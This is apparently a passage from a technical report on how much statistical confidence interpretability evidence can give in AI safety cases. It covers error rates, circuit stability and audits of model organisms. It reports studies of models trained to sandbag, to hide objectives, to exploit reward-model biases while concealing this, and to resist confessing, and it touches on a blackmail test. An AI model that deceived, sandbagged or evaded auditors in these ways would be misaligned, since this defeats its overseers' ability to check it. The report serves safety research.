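The chance of wrongly approving a drug under the looser rule also depends on how many of the outcomes the drug really affects. If it works on one outcome and not the other, the rule could approve it almost 15.8% of the time. With 40 tests, loosening α until 40 false claims have a 5% chance of all passing would let each test pass a false claim 93% of the time. This would give almost no protection against an argument with one false claim, even though it would usually catch an argument in which every claim is false. The FDA does not allow a looser α when a drug must improve every outcome, and a safety assessor should not allow it either.

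### What 40 passes are worth

Suppose the developer runs all 40 tests and every claim passes. This does not imply that the argument is 95% certain to be sound, even though an unsound argument had at most a 5% chance of passing. An example with round numbers shows why.

Suppose each claim has a 5% chance of being false before testing, independently of the others. Each test passes 5% of false claims and rejects 10% of true ones. The probability that a claim is true and passes is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, and the probability that it is false and passes is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. Of the claims that pass, 0.855/0.8575, or 99.7%, are true. If all 40 claims pass, the chance that all 40 are true is 0.997085⁴⁰, or about 89%.

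Out of a million such arguments, about 128,500 have 40 true claims, and 1.5% of these, or about 1,900, pass every test. The other 871,500 contain at least one false claim, and about 235 of them pass. So only about 1 in 3,700 of the unsound arguments pass, far below the guaranteed 5%. But nearly all the sound arguments fail too, so about 235 of the 2,135 that pass, or 11%, are unsound.

The 5% guarantee is frequentist and describes how often the procedure would pass an argument containing a false claim. The 89% is a posterior probability, the probability that the claims are true given the test results, and it also depends on how many claims were false to begin with.

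| Share of claims false before testing | Chance that all 40 pass | Chance that all 40 are true if they all pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 98% |
| 5% | 0.2% | 89% |
| 20% | 0.0003% | 58% |
| 50% | Almost zero | 12% |

The frequentist guarantee is 5% in every row. Someone who reads it as 95% confidence in the argument will be too cautious in the top row and far too confident in the bottom one. But 40 passes would be so unlikely in the bottom row that an assessor who saw them should suspect the tests or the assumptions before believing the claims.

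Still, passing the tests raises the chance that all 40 claims are true from 13% to 89%. To reach 95%, the developer could lower each test's false-positive rate from 5% to about 2.2%. Rejecting fewer true claims would hardly change the 89%, but it would make a sound argument much more likely to pass every test.

### Claims chosen because they passed

All these figures assume that the analysts fixed each claim before they tested it. Rubin (2026), in *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach*, considers a researcher who tests 20 hypotheses at the 5% level, finds one significant result and reports only that one. On the error statistical view, which Rubin attributes to Mayo and others, the relevant error rate is that of the whole search, which can be as high as 64%. Rubin argues instead that the rate depends on the inference the researcher reports. The reported hypothesis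 was tested only once, so on this view its error rate is still 5%.

Rubin is right about that one hypothesis on its own. But an assessor of a safety case needs to know how often the developer's process puts a false claim into the argument, and that depends partly on the search. Suppose analysts try 20 descriptions of a feature, all wrong, and put forward whichever one passes. If the tests are independent, at least one false description will pass 64% of the time. The limit for the whole 40-claim argument then rises from 5% to 64%.

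So a developer who needs no correction across the 40 claims may well need one within each claim. Testing 20 descriptions at 0.25% each would restore the 5% level. The analysts could instead choose a description freely using one dataset, then test only that description, at 5%, on fresh data.

### Tests that presume the circuit is right

The guarantee also requires the null hypothesis to be that the claim is false. An early set of tests for circuits put it the other way round. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, wrote three null hypotheses that an ideal circuit would satisfy:

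- The circuit and the full model are about equally likely to outperform each other on a random input (equivalence).
- With the circuit knocked out, the rest of the model's performance on the task is statistically independent of the full model's (independence).
- Each connection in the circuit matters more than most irrelevant connections added at random (minimality).

Shi and colleagues tried the tests on six circuits. The two synthetic circuits, compiled into small models from known programs, passed all three tests. A circuit for continuing repeated sequences passed independence and minimality, and one for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The remaining two, both in OpenAI's early language model GPT-2 Small, failed all three tests. One picks out the indirect object of a sentence, and the other completes a range of years with a later year. They could remove about half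 the connections from the year circuit without making it less faithful to the model. The circuits found by researchers were still much better than random ones of the same kind, so they did capture something real about the models.

These failures are informative because a circuit fails only when the data show a flaw. Passes are less informative, since a circuit can pass simply because the data are too few or too noisy to reveal its flaws. Shi and colleagues also applied the Bonferroni correction across a circuit's connections, which makes it harder to declare any one connection unnecessary and so makes the circuit more likely to pass. The correction therefore reduces the risk of wrongly failing a sound circuit, but the assessor of a safety case needs to avoid accepting a flawed one. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss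 a real flaw. To use such tests in a safety case, a developer would have to reverse the null hypothesis, so that a circuit would fail if there were too little data.

### Separating real features from chance correlations

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied false discovery control to features from a sparse autoencoder for Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. The task was to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Enkhbayar kept the 512 features with the highest average activation, out of 32,768, and measured them on 4,096 sentences.

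The method gives each feature a knockoff, an artificial copy with the same pattern of correlations with the other features but no connection of its own to the labels. A regression then predicts the labels from features and knockoffs together. Each feature's score is the size of its coefficient minus the size of its knockoff's coefficient. A useless feature is as likely to score below zero as above it, so the number of very negative scores gives an estimate of how many very positive scores are due to chance. The procedure picks the lowest threshold t for which

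(1 + number of scores at or below −t) / (number of scores at or above t) ≤ 10%

The threshold was 0.158, and 129 features reached it. At most 11 features can have scored −0.158 or lower, because any more would have pushed the ratio above 10%.

Enkhbayar suggests that researchers can now report that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives". This overstates the guarantee, which limits only the average share of false positives over many repetitions of the study. At the 10% limit, about 13 false positives would be typical, but this particular list could contain 30.

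Enkhbayar also concludes that the 383 unselected features, 75% of the total, are noise or spurious correlations. The procedure cannot establish this, because it limits false positives but not the number of real features it misses. If the unselected features were all useless, about half should have positive scores, and 203 of the 383 did, so many of them may really be useless for this task. But a feature with a weak signal would often score near zero as well, and Enkhbayar did not measure how many such features the method can detect.

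Even a feature that truly adds nothing to this regression may be meaningful. The regression includes all 512 features, so one that tracks sentiment well may add nothing if several others carry the same information. A feature that responds to French text or computer code would not help sort film reviews, even if its label is accurate. Dropping a feature from a safety analysis because it failed this test would therefore be a mistake.

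The 10% target also may not hold. Knockoffs guarantee it only if they imitate the distribution of the real features, and Enkhbayar drew them from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with matching averages and correlations. Sparse autoencoder features are exactly zero on many inputs, while a Gaussian variable is essentially never exactly zero. Even the ten highest-scoring features were active on only 5% to 74% of inputs. The paper's abstract acknowledges the Gaussian stand-in, but its introduction describes the method as making no assumption of normality, which is wrong for the version used. The actual false discovery rate could be above or below 10%. One way to check would be to generate artificial labels from a known set of features and count how many wrong features the procedure selects, which can't be done with real film reviews because nobody knows which features are correct.

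The study gives a promising list of candidate features, but the knockoff procedure detects only their association with the labels. Before using one as a premise in a safety case, analysts would still have to describe what the feature does and test that description by intervening on the model.

### Certifying a score while watching it

Analysts often watch the scores from interventions come in and stop when they look good. This also gives a false claim extra chances to pass. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) offers a remedy that can be added to existing experiments. The analyst first states the estimand, the quantity to be estimated, which is the average of a score between 0 and 1 over stated distributions of inputs and interventions. The method then gives a range for that average, adjusted for the repeated checking.

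If the analyst fixes the number of runs in advance, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives the number required. To estimate the average within ±ε, with a probability of at most δ of being wrong, the analyst needs

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

An ordinary interval of this kind is not valid if the analyst keeps checking and stops when the result looks good. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, which have at least a 1 − δ chance of containing the true average at every check simultaneously. The simplest version assigns a small part of δ to each step, in amounts that shrink fast enough to add up to δ. After 5,000 runs with δ at 5%, its range is ±0.046, wider than the ±0.019 for an analyst who looked only once. A second version, based on a betting argument, gives much narrower ranges when the scores vary little.

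Asiaee tried this on GPT-2 Small with the indirect-object task. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The experimenter runs the model on a corrupted version of the prompt, copies in the activity of a few attention heads (components that move information between words) from the normal run, and measures how much of the normal behaviour returns. Five circuits of 3 to 13 heads recovered 96% to 97% of the normal behaviour on average. For the 13-head circuit, the betting method certified an average recovery of at least 90% after 102 runs and at least 95% after 357. The simpler method needed 1,875 runs to certify 90% and could not certify 95% within 2,000.

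In a separate check on a network that recognises handwritten digits, Asiaee repeated an evaluation 500 times, looking at the result after every ten inputs. The betting ranges had a nominal 95% guarantee and contained the true value 96.6% of the time, so the guarantee held despite the frequent looks.

Random error is hardly a problem when the guarantee is extended to many claims, because the number of runs needed per claim grows slowly with the number of claims. For one claim with δ = 5% and ε = 0.05, the fixed-sample formula requires 738 runs. To have 95% confidence that all 40 ranges are correct at once, the developer replaces δ with δ/40. This doubles ln(2/δ), from ln 40 to ln 1,600, because 1,600 is 40 squared. Each claim then needs 1,476 runs. With 400 claims, each would need about 2.6 times as many runs as a single claim does.

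### Errors that more data cannot reduce

The certified score can still measure the wrong thing. In the digit network, Asiaee tested a simplified version that kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. The test swaps some of the units' values for their values on another image and checks whether the simplified network still agrees with the original. Agreement was 0.99 when each unit was swapped 10% of the time and 0.69 when each was swapped half the time. Both figures are accurate, and a safety case could truthfully quote either one. Under the heavier swapping, the score also depended on the metric. One measure of agreement gave 0.67 and another gave 0.58, with ranges that did not overlap.

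The same issue arises with GPT-2 Small, where Shi and colleagues' circuit for the indirect-object task failed all three of their tests, while Asiaee's circuits for that task earned certificates of over 90%. These results are compatible because copying a few heads' activity back in can restore a behaviour even if the circuit has superfluous parts or other heads could do the same job. But a safety case would be wrong to cite the certificate as proof that the circuit is the model's whole mechanism for the task, and no number of further runs would reveal the error. Asiaee states that the method does not guarantee that the chosen metric captures the mechanism of interest.

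Every error rate described so far has the same limit. Rubin stresses that the level of a test covers only random sampling error and assumes no systematic error in the theory, method, data or analysis. The chance of wrongly accepting the claim that people actually care about may be much higher than α. With 1.6 million runs, Hoeffding's formula would put each of 40 scores within about ±0.0015. But if the test inputs differ from those the model will meet in use, the developer has precisely estimated the scores for the test inputs, not for the inputs in use.

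The tests in the earlier example had a nominal 5% chance of passing a false claim. If the metric or the test inputs are so poor that the tests really pass 30% of false claims, the chance that all 40 claims are true, given that they all pass, falls from 89% to about 50%. Dividing α by 40 would not fix this, because the extra false passes do not come from chance.

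## Experiments that repeat an interpretability analysis under different choices

Statistical corrections deal with chance, but a claim may also depend on the analysts' choice of data, metric and ablation method (the way they switch off parts of the model). To check this, researchers can repeat the analysis on the same model and behaviour with a different seed, dataset, metric or ablation method, and see whether the claim still holds. They can also run the analysis on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, to see whether the analysis still produces an explanation.

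### Explanations of random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the fish's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it did not correct for multiple tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, and that correcting for multiple tests removes only the easy cases.

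Some cases are harder because a random network still passes on information about its input. The researchers gave random weights to BERT, an early language model, and trained probes on its activations to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The probes did better than guessing, so a probe that beats guessing on a trained model may also be picking up information that was already in the words.

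They propose comparing the trained model with many random copies of the same architecture. If an analyst runs the full analysis on B random networks, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

On film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 random networks. When the probes identified parts of speech instead, only those on the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks. A third experiment used the small language model Pythia-160M to predict the locations of places from their names. The model's raw word representations explained about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly above 45%. The model had therefore learned some geography, but much less than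 a comparison with guessing would suggest.

A probe that relies on the input words may still work as a monitor, but supporting the claim that the model has a mechanism for judging sentiment requires the stronger comparison.

The test takes fairly little compute, since 20 random networks are enough to reach a p-value below 5%. Stricter thresholds require more networks, so an analyst who tries 20 descriptions of a feature and tests each at 0.25% would need at least 399. Feature labels also need to be compared against random networks, because *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that the usual automatic scores fail to distinguish trained networks from random ones.

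### One network, many perfect explanations

A claim can pass this test even if many other claims fit equally well. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data could, in principle, single out one value for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable, using networks small enough to check every candidate explanation.

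They trained one of their networks, which had two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits in the network that each computed this perfectly on their own. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each as a set of logic gates, or about 45,500 explanations in total. When they increased the width of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one explanation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, so networks trained on more tasks may be less ambiguous, but the effect levelled off after four gates.

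*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a simpler example. A network copies its input to two internal nodes, A and B, and its output is on if either node is on. A circuit containing only A reproduces the network's behaviour perfectly, and so does one containing only B. Preferring the smallest circuit does not help choose between them, because they are the same size, and more data of the same kind would not help either.

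The analyst can instead distinguish the circuits by forcing each node on while the input is off. Forcing A on turns the output on, which the B-only circuit cannot explain. Forcing B on also turns the output on, which rules out the A-only circuit. Only the circuit with both nodes fits both results. The analyst knows which interventions to try in this example, but finding them is the main difficulty in a large network.

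Whether the ambiguity matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation could be useful for prediction or control without being unique. But if the output in the example were a dangerous behaviour, and a developer removed A because a perfect circuit ran through it, the behaviour would continue through B.

### How circuits change with the data and settings

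Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can repeat a search and compare the results. The usual measure is the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) applies this measure to circuits from GPT-2 Small and two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2. It covers three tasks, which are the indirect-object task, subject-verb agreement, and completing a range of years.

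They first measured how much each connection in GPT-2 Small mattered on each input. Even with exact measurements, the effect of a typical connection varied between inputs by about half its average size. With the faster approximation that analysts normally use, the variation often exceeded the average. Using enough inputs would reduce much of this noise, but a search also uses a cutoff to decide which connections to keep, and small changes can move many connections across it.

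Méloux and colleagues then drew 100 new datasets from each original one by sampling with replacement, and repeated the circuit search on each. The average Jaccard index was 0.561, which means that two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their connections. Results were more stable with fresh examples (0.790) and paraphrased prompts (0.799). They tentatively suggest that researchers should call a circuit stable only if the average index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resampled datasets.

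Changing the settings had larger effects. On the year task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, one combination of settings gave a circuit of 28 connections and another gave one of 10. The two circuits shared only three connections (a Jaccard index of 0.086). Yet their answers differed from the full model's 19% and 20% of the time, so performance gives little reason to prefer either one.

The comparison on the indirect-object task is less informative because every circuit in it gave a different answer from the model on at least 69% of inputs. Two of these circuits shared only one connection, but an analyst should reject such circuits before asking whether they agree.

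The features an analysis finds can also depend on the random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries of about 131,000 features on the same part of Llama 3 8B with the same data. Dictionaries that differed only in their random seed shared 30% of their features. This is a particular problem for claims of absence, because an analyst who finds no deception feature in one dictionary might have found one in another.

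Méloux and colleagues distinguish instability from non-identifiability. Unstable results could come from noise that better methods would remove, whereas a non-identifiable explanation stays ambiguous even with unlimited data. Instability in a circuit also doesn't necessarily change the conclusion drawn from it, because two circuits that share few connections could still support the same claim in a safety case.

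### 15,840 analyses of one behaviour

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how often the written explanation changes when the analysis is repeated. The EU AI Act motivated the study because it requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. If a provider files an explanation based on a circuit, a second competent analyst with the same model and tools should reach a compatible one.

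Mahale tested GPT-2 Small on the indirect-object task and varied seven choices: the search objective, the ablation method, the source of corrupted inputs, the evaluation metric, the size threshold, the prompt wording and the random seed. Every option came from published software. *CircuitKIT* (2026) notes that changing just one of these choices, the ablation method, can reverse the ranking of circuit-finding methods. Mahale fixed the plan before the main run and drafted two abstracts in advance, one for each possible outcome.

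A fixed program turned each circuit into one of nine possible claims about which layers of the model dominate (early, middle or late) and how widely the circuit spreads (sparse, moderate or distributed). One of the seven search objectives crashed, which left 15,840 combinations of choices, or specifications. Of these, 7,561 produced a claim, and in the rest no circuit met the threshold.

The claims differed in 73.2% of pairs of specifications. The most common claim, "early layers, distributed", came from 41.1% of the specifications, and the next, "late layers, sparse", came from 28.5%. Mahale proposes that a provider should file a claim only if a large majority of defensible analyses produce it, with 80% as the loosest standard. Even in the vaguest version tested, a choice between two statements, the more common statement came from only 72.9% of the specifications.

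Using the same evaluation metric throughout reduced disagreement the most, but the claims still differed in 59.4% of pairs. Fixing the seed, which determined the sample of prompts, reduced disagreement by less than 0.1 percentage points. A developer who repeated the analysis and changed only the seed would therefore have seen almost none of the disagreement.

Much of the disagreement came from circuit size. The circuits ranged from 10 connections to 10,000, out of 32,491 in the model. When Mahale removed size from the claim and compared only circuits of equal size, the statement about layers still differed in 27.1% of pairs, which is a fairer measure of disagreement about where the behaviour happens.

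Size also distorts the comparison with random circuits. A random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touches every component of the model, so all random circuits that large give the same claim. This lowers the pooled figure for random circuits. Across all sizes, their claims differed in 67.7% of pairs, slightly less than claims from discovered circuits. At equal sizes, the full claims differed in 27.5% of pairs for discovered circuits and 42.3% for random ones. Discovered circuits do carry information about the model, but they improve only modestly on random choice.

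The 73.2% also includes many analyses that a careful reviewer would reject. About a third of the claims came from circuits with only 10 connections, and the smallest circuits answered only about 51% of examples correctly. Circuits with 5,000 or more connections all gave the most common claim and account for 87% of its support, but their agreement is weak evidence because random circuits of that size agree with each other just as completely. The disagreement among mid-sized circuits is harder to dismiss, since 57% of pairs still differed at 2,000 connections.

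### Whether different circuits do the same thing

The best objection to treating these differences as errors is that a model may contain many interchangeable routes to the same output. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this on a copying task. The model sees a sequence of unrelated words, then the start of the same sequence again, and must continue it. The researchers varied only how common the words were and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

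Circuits from different groups of words overlapped only partly, with an average Jaccard index of 0.37 in the largest model. Even when the researchers repeated the search with fresh samples from the same group of words, only 21–27% of the connections appeared in all three runs. But each circuit performed almost exactly as well on the other runs' test data as on its own.

They then added the connections that appeared for only one group of words to a core shared by every group. These connections improved performance on other groups 81–97% as much as on their own. In the four larger models, the connections shared by at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the smaller core lacked. When the researchers replaced these four models' internal activity on common words with their activity on rare words, the models gave the answer that matched the replacement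 at least 94% of the time.

The method detected a real difference in six small models that the researchers had trained to answer either by copying or from memory, correctly showing that the two routes did not transfer. Interchangeability was also limited in the 1.4-billion-parameter model, where circuits found with rarer words scored 92% on common words, but circuits found with common words scored only 72% on rarer ones.

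Mahale anticipated this objection and tested whether the circuits in the GPT-2 study answered the same examples correctly. They matched on 60.3% of examples. Cohen's kappa adjusts this figure for the matches expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Chance alone would give about 59.7% agreement here, so kappa was only 0.015. Mahale concluded that the circuits were not interchangeable.

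The result shows that the circuits behave differently on some inputs, but it does not show that their mechanisms differ. Bayat Makou and colleagues also found kappa near zero between circuits from repeated searches on the same group of words, even though those circuits transferred almost perfectly. If two circuits each answer 95% of examples correctly, they may fail on different borderline cases while doing the same computation on the rest. A transfer test on the GPT-2 circuits would be more informative, but Mahale did not run one.

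The two studies also searched for circuits differently. Bayat Makou and colleagues mostly used a method that removes connections one at a time and checks the effect, while Mahale used faster methods that rank connections by estimated importance. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tried a ranking method at the same circuit sizes, its circuits kept only 2–15% of the accuracy of the four larger models, compared with 79–99% for their main method. Some of the disagreement in the GPT-2 study may therefore arise because the methods found poor circuits, and some because there are several good circuits to find.

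### From disagreement to a minimum error rate

If only one of the possible claims can be true, disagreement sets a minimum on the error rate. Let q be the share of analyses that give the true claim. Two analyses picked at random are both right with probability q², and they agree whenever both are right. The rate of agreement is therefore at least q², which gives

q ≤ √(1 − rate of disagreement)

Given the 73.2% disagreement in the GPT-2 study, at most 51.8% of the analyses can be right. The frequency of each claim gives a tighter limit. The most common claim appeared in 41.1% of the analyses, so even if it is true, at least 58.9% of the analyses gave a false claim.

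| Claims compared | Pairs that differ | Most that can be right, from disagreement alone | Most that can be right, from the most common claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers and spread, nine claims | 73.2% | 51.8% | 41.1% |
| Layers only, three claims | 57.3% | 65.3% | 47.9% |
| Layers only, circuits of equal size | 27.1% | 85.4% | Not reported |
| Vaguest version, two claims | 39.5% | 77.8% | 72.9% |

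These limits apply to an analyst who picks one specification at random. Someone who has seen all 7,561 results, or has other evidence about the model, could reasonably be more than 41.1% confident that the most common claim is true. The percentages also depend on which specifications are in the set, and might be very different without the 10-connection circuits.

The limits don't hold if several claims can be true together. In the network with nodes A and B, suppose half the analysts report that A alone can produce the output, and half report that B alone can. Pairs of analysts disagree about half the time, even though every analyst is right. If the two groups instead reported that the output depends only on A or only on B, they would all be wrong, with the same rate of disagreement.

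How much a claim's instability matters therefore depends on its wording. If several circuits can each produce a behaviour, "this circuit can produce the behaviour" is still true of each one, but "this is the circuit for the behaviour" is false. A developer who wants to disable a behaviour may need a claim of intermediate strength, that removing the circuit removes the behaviour. In the copying study, removing any one of the 75 circuits cut accuracy to below 0.5%, so this claim held for all of them even though their connections differed.

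The same formula can be used to check the coding agent's 40 claims. If a method gives the true claim 95% of the time and only one claim can be true, pairs of analyses should disagree at most 9.75% of the time. For 95% confidence in the whole argument, the method must give the true claim 99.87% of the time, and pairs should then disagree at most about 0.25% of the time. The disagreement rates in the table are all well above both figures. Only the circuits with 5,000 or more connections agreed that well, but so did random circuits of that size, so a developer relying on claims like these would need evidence beyond a single circuit analysis.

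It is unclear how far these results extend to the most capable models. The circuit experiments used models with at most 1.4 billion parameters and simple tasks such as copying words or matching a verb to its subject. Mahale has planned a replication on Pythia-160M but has not yet run it. In the variance study, circuits were less stable in the billion-parameter Llama models than in GPT-2 Small. In the copying study, circuits also overlapped less in larger models, but their extra connections remained largely interchangeable. None of these experiments tested a claim such as "the model thinks this is a test", where it is less obvious which behaviour to measure.

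Agreement between analyses does not set a corresponding maximum on the error rate, because every analysis might share the same mistake. The random circuits with 1,000 or more connections agreed perfectly even though they contained no discovered mechanism.

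## Experiments with planted mechanisms: how often the search misses

Checking an analysis against a known answer can expose mistakes that every analyst makes, which repeating the analysis cannot do. Researchers can create a known answer by deliberately training a model to have a particular flaw. They then give this model, called a model organism, to investigators who don't know what the flaw is. The detection rate is the share of attempts in which the investigators find the flaw. To measure false positives, researchers also need to give investigators models without a planted flaw and count how often they report one.

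In a safety case, the detection rate matters most for claims that a mechanism is absent. Finding no deception circuit is weak evidence that none exists if the same search usually misses deception circuits that researchers have planted.

### Auditing games and a benchmark of 56 models

In an auditing game, teams search a model for a behaviour that someone has planted. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes two games from 2025. In the game run by Marks and colleagues, three of four teams found the model's hidden objective, which was to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers during training. In the game run by Taylor and colleagues, the models were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests, and studying their outputs was not enough to identify them. Three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true detection rate from 19% to 99%, and the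 same people cannot play again once they know the answer.

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI investigator and built many more targets. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, or faking solutions to impossible programming problems. Some copies learned the behaviour from example conversations, and others from 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the model had shown it. They also trained every copy not to confess. The milder version of this training taught the model to imitate evasive answers, and the harsher version also penalised revealing ones. This produced 56 models, one for each combination of behaviour, planting method and type of training against confession.

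The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned the target, wrote up to 25,000 tokens (words or word fragments) of its own, and then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right. Each combination of model and tools had 16 runs.

| Tools added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many varied passages for the target to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
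| Many prompts that make the target write the user's side of a chat | 53.2% |
| Many forced openings for the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools uses the model's internals. On models that were trained on documents and had the milder training against confession, interpretability tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the harsher training, they lowered it by more than three percentage points. Success also depended heavily on how the models were trained. Averaged over all tools, it was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, although both had the same 14 behaviours.

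An investigator can fail to draw the right conclusion even when a tool finds the right evidence. For the model that faked programming solutions, a sparse autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator still asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. Sparse autoencoders helped more with a model biased against AI regulation, raising the number of successful runs from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16. Haiku 4.5 is a small model by current standards, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable investigators may use these tools better.

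These success rates differ somewhat from the detection rates that a safety case needs, because the investigator knew there was something to find and had ten guesses. If each successful run contained exactly one right guess, only 5.8% of the guesses made with the best tool were right. An auditor of a real model has the harder task of deciding whether anything is wrong at all. The rates also don't measure how often the investigator would report a problem in a model that had none, because all 56 models had a planted behaviour. The honesty steering results give some reason for concern about such false alarms, since steered models often produced false confessions of misalignment, which the investigator then pursued.

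The averages combine very different detection rates for different behaviours. With chat alone, the investigator identified a model's excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but its habit of deferring to users who were wrong in only 17 of 64. Repeating a search helps little with a flaw that the search nearly always misses.

### Turning activations into sentences

A sparse autoencoder can only identify concepts in its dictionary, and somebody then has to interpret them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a tool that describes activations in text. It has two modules, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer takes one activation vector and generates a description of it. The reconstructor tries to reproduce the vector from that description alone.

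The modules first learn from guesses. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and writes down what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer learns to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse. Reinforcement learning follows, in which the verbalizer earns more reward the closer the reconstructor gets to the original vector. The reconstructor keeps learning at the same time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure the result as

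fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

The fraction of variance explained is 0 for a model that always outputs the mean and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. The finished autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8, leaving 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained.

The reward depends on whether a description is useful to the reconstructor, which a false description can be. When researchers trained a small open model's autoencoder starting from deliberately false guesses, it scored nearly as high as a normal one (0.68 against 0.70), though more than 99% of its statements were false.

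Anyone can check the tool's statements about the input text against the text itself. For the autoencoder trained on Claude Opus 4.6, about 64% of statements about the text's themes were true, compared with 28% of those naming a person, place or other entity and 24% of those giving specific details. The false statements were usually related to the topic. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the tool named a real historical source that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false statements stayed roughly constant during training. Statements that recurred at several neighbouring positions in the text were more likely to be true.

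A safety case would rely on statements about the model's reasoning, and nobody can check those statements this way. For instance, the coding agent's argument includes a claim about whether the model thinks it is being tested, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined indirectly. They sampled 50 positions from each response and flagged the response if any of the 50 descriptions indicated that the model suspected a test. The flag rate rose when they steered the model towards thinking it was in a test, and tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a flag rate of 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and below 1% on ordinary conversations with users.

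The method also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, probably falsely, because both were about designing evaluations. It failed more clearly in a test of whether Opus 4.6 would blackmail an engineer. The autoencoder flagged fewer responses than the number in which the model wrote that it suspected a test. The method sampled only 50 positions from a response thousands of tokens long, but even the descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion did not mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure to compare conditions, not to estimate how often a model suspects a test.

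They also tested the tool on a model organism that Marks and colleagues had built from Claude Haiku 3.5. The model had been trained on documents about an invented research paper, which listed 52 biases in the systems that score AI answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. One supposed bias was giving higher scores to recipes that contained chocolate. An auditing agent had to find the common cause of the resulting odd behaviours.

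Without access to the training data, the agent found the cause in 12% to 15% of attempts with a natural language autoencoder and in less than 3% without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. Even with the autoencoder, then, it missed the cause at least 85% of the time. When the agent could search the documents from the model's first stage of training, it did well without the autoencoder, and adding the autoencoder did not help.

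Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also helped the autoencoder by training it on the layer where earlier work had found a feature for these biases. Autoencoders trained on a later layer often mentioned individual biases but not their common cause. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose.

### Searching neuron by neuron

Some researchers have gone back to individual neurons, which need no dictionary or second model. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by what activates them and what they contribute to the model's output, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A classifier is therefore probably the better choice for a developer who has good labelled examples,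 while neurons are more useful when nobody has collected any.

To audit fine-tuned models, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron with the same neuron in the original model. This helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in several kinds of model organism, including models with secret triggers and models that had become broadly misaligned after narrow training. The method requires an earlier version of the model, and it might miss a flaw that was already present in that version.

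They also studied models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the forgetting methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A developer would have been wrong to claim the knowledge was gone just because the model now failed a test about it.

### How accurate automatic labels are

An automatic label can be wrong in two ways, which are measured by precision and recall. Precision is the share of predicted activations that occur, and recall is the share of actual activations that the label predicts. A label can score high on one and low on the other.

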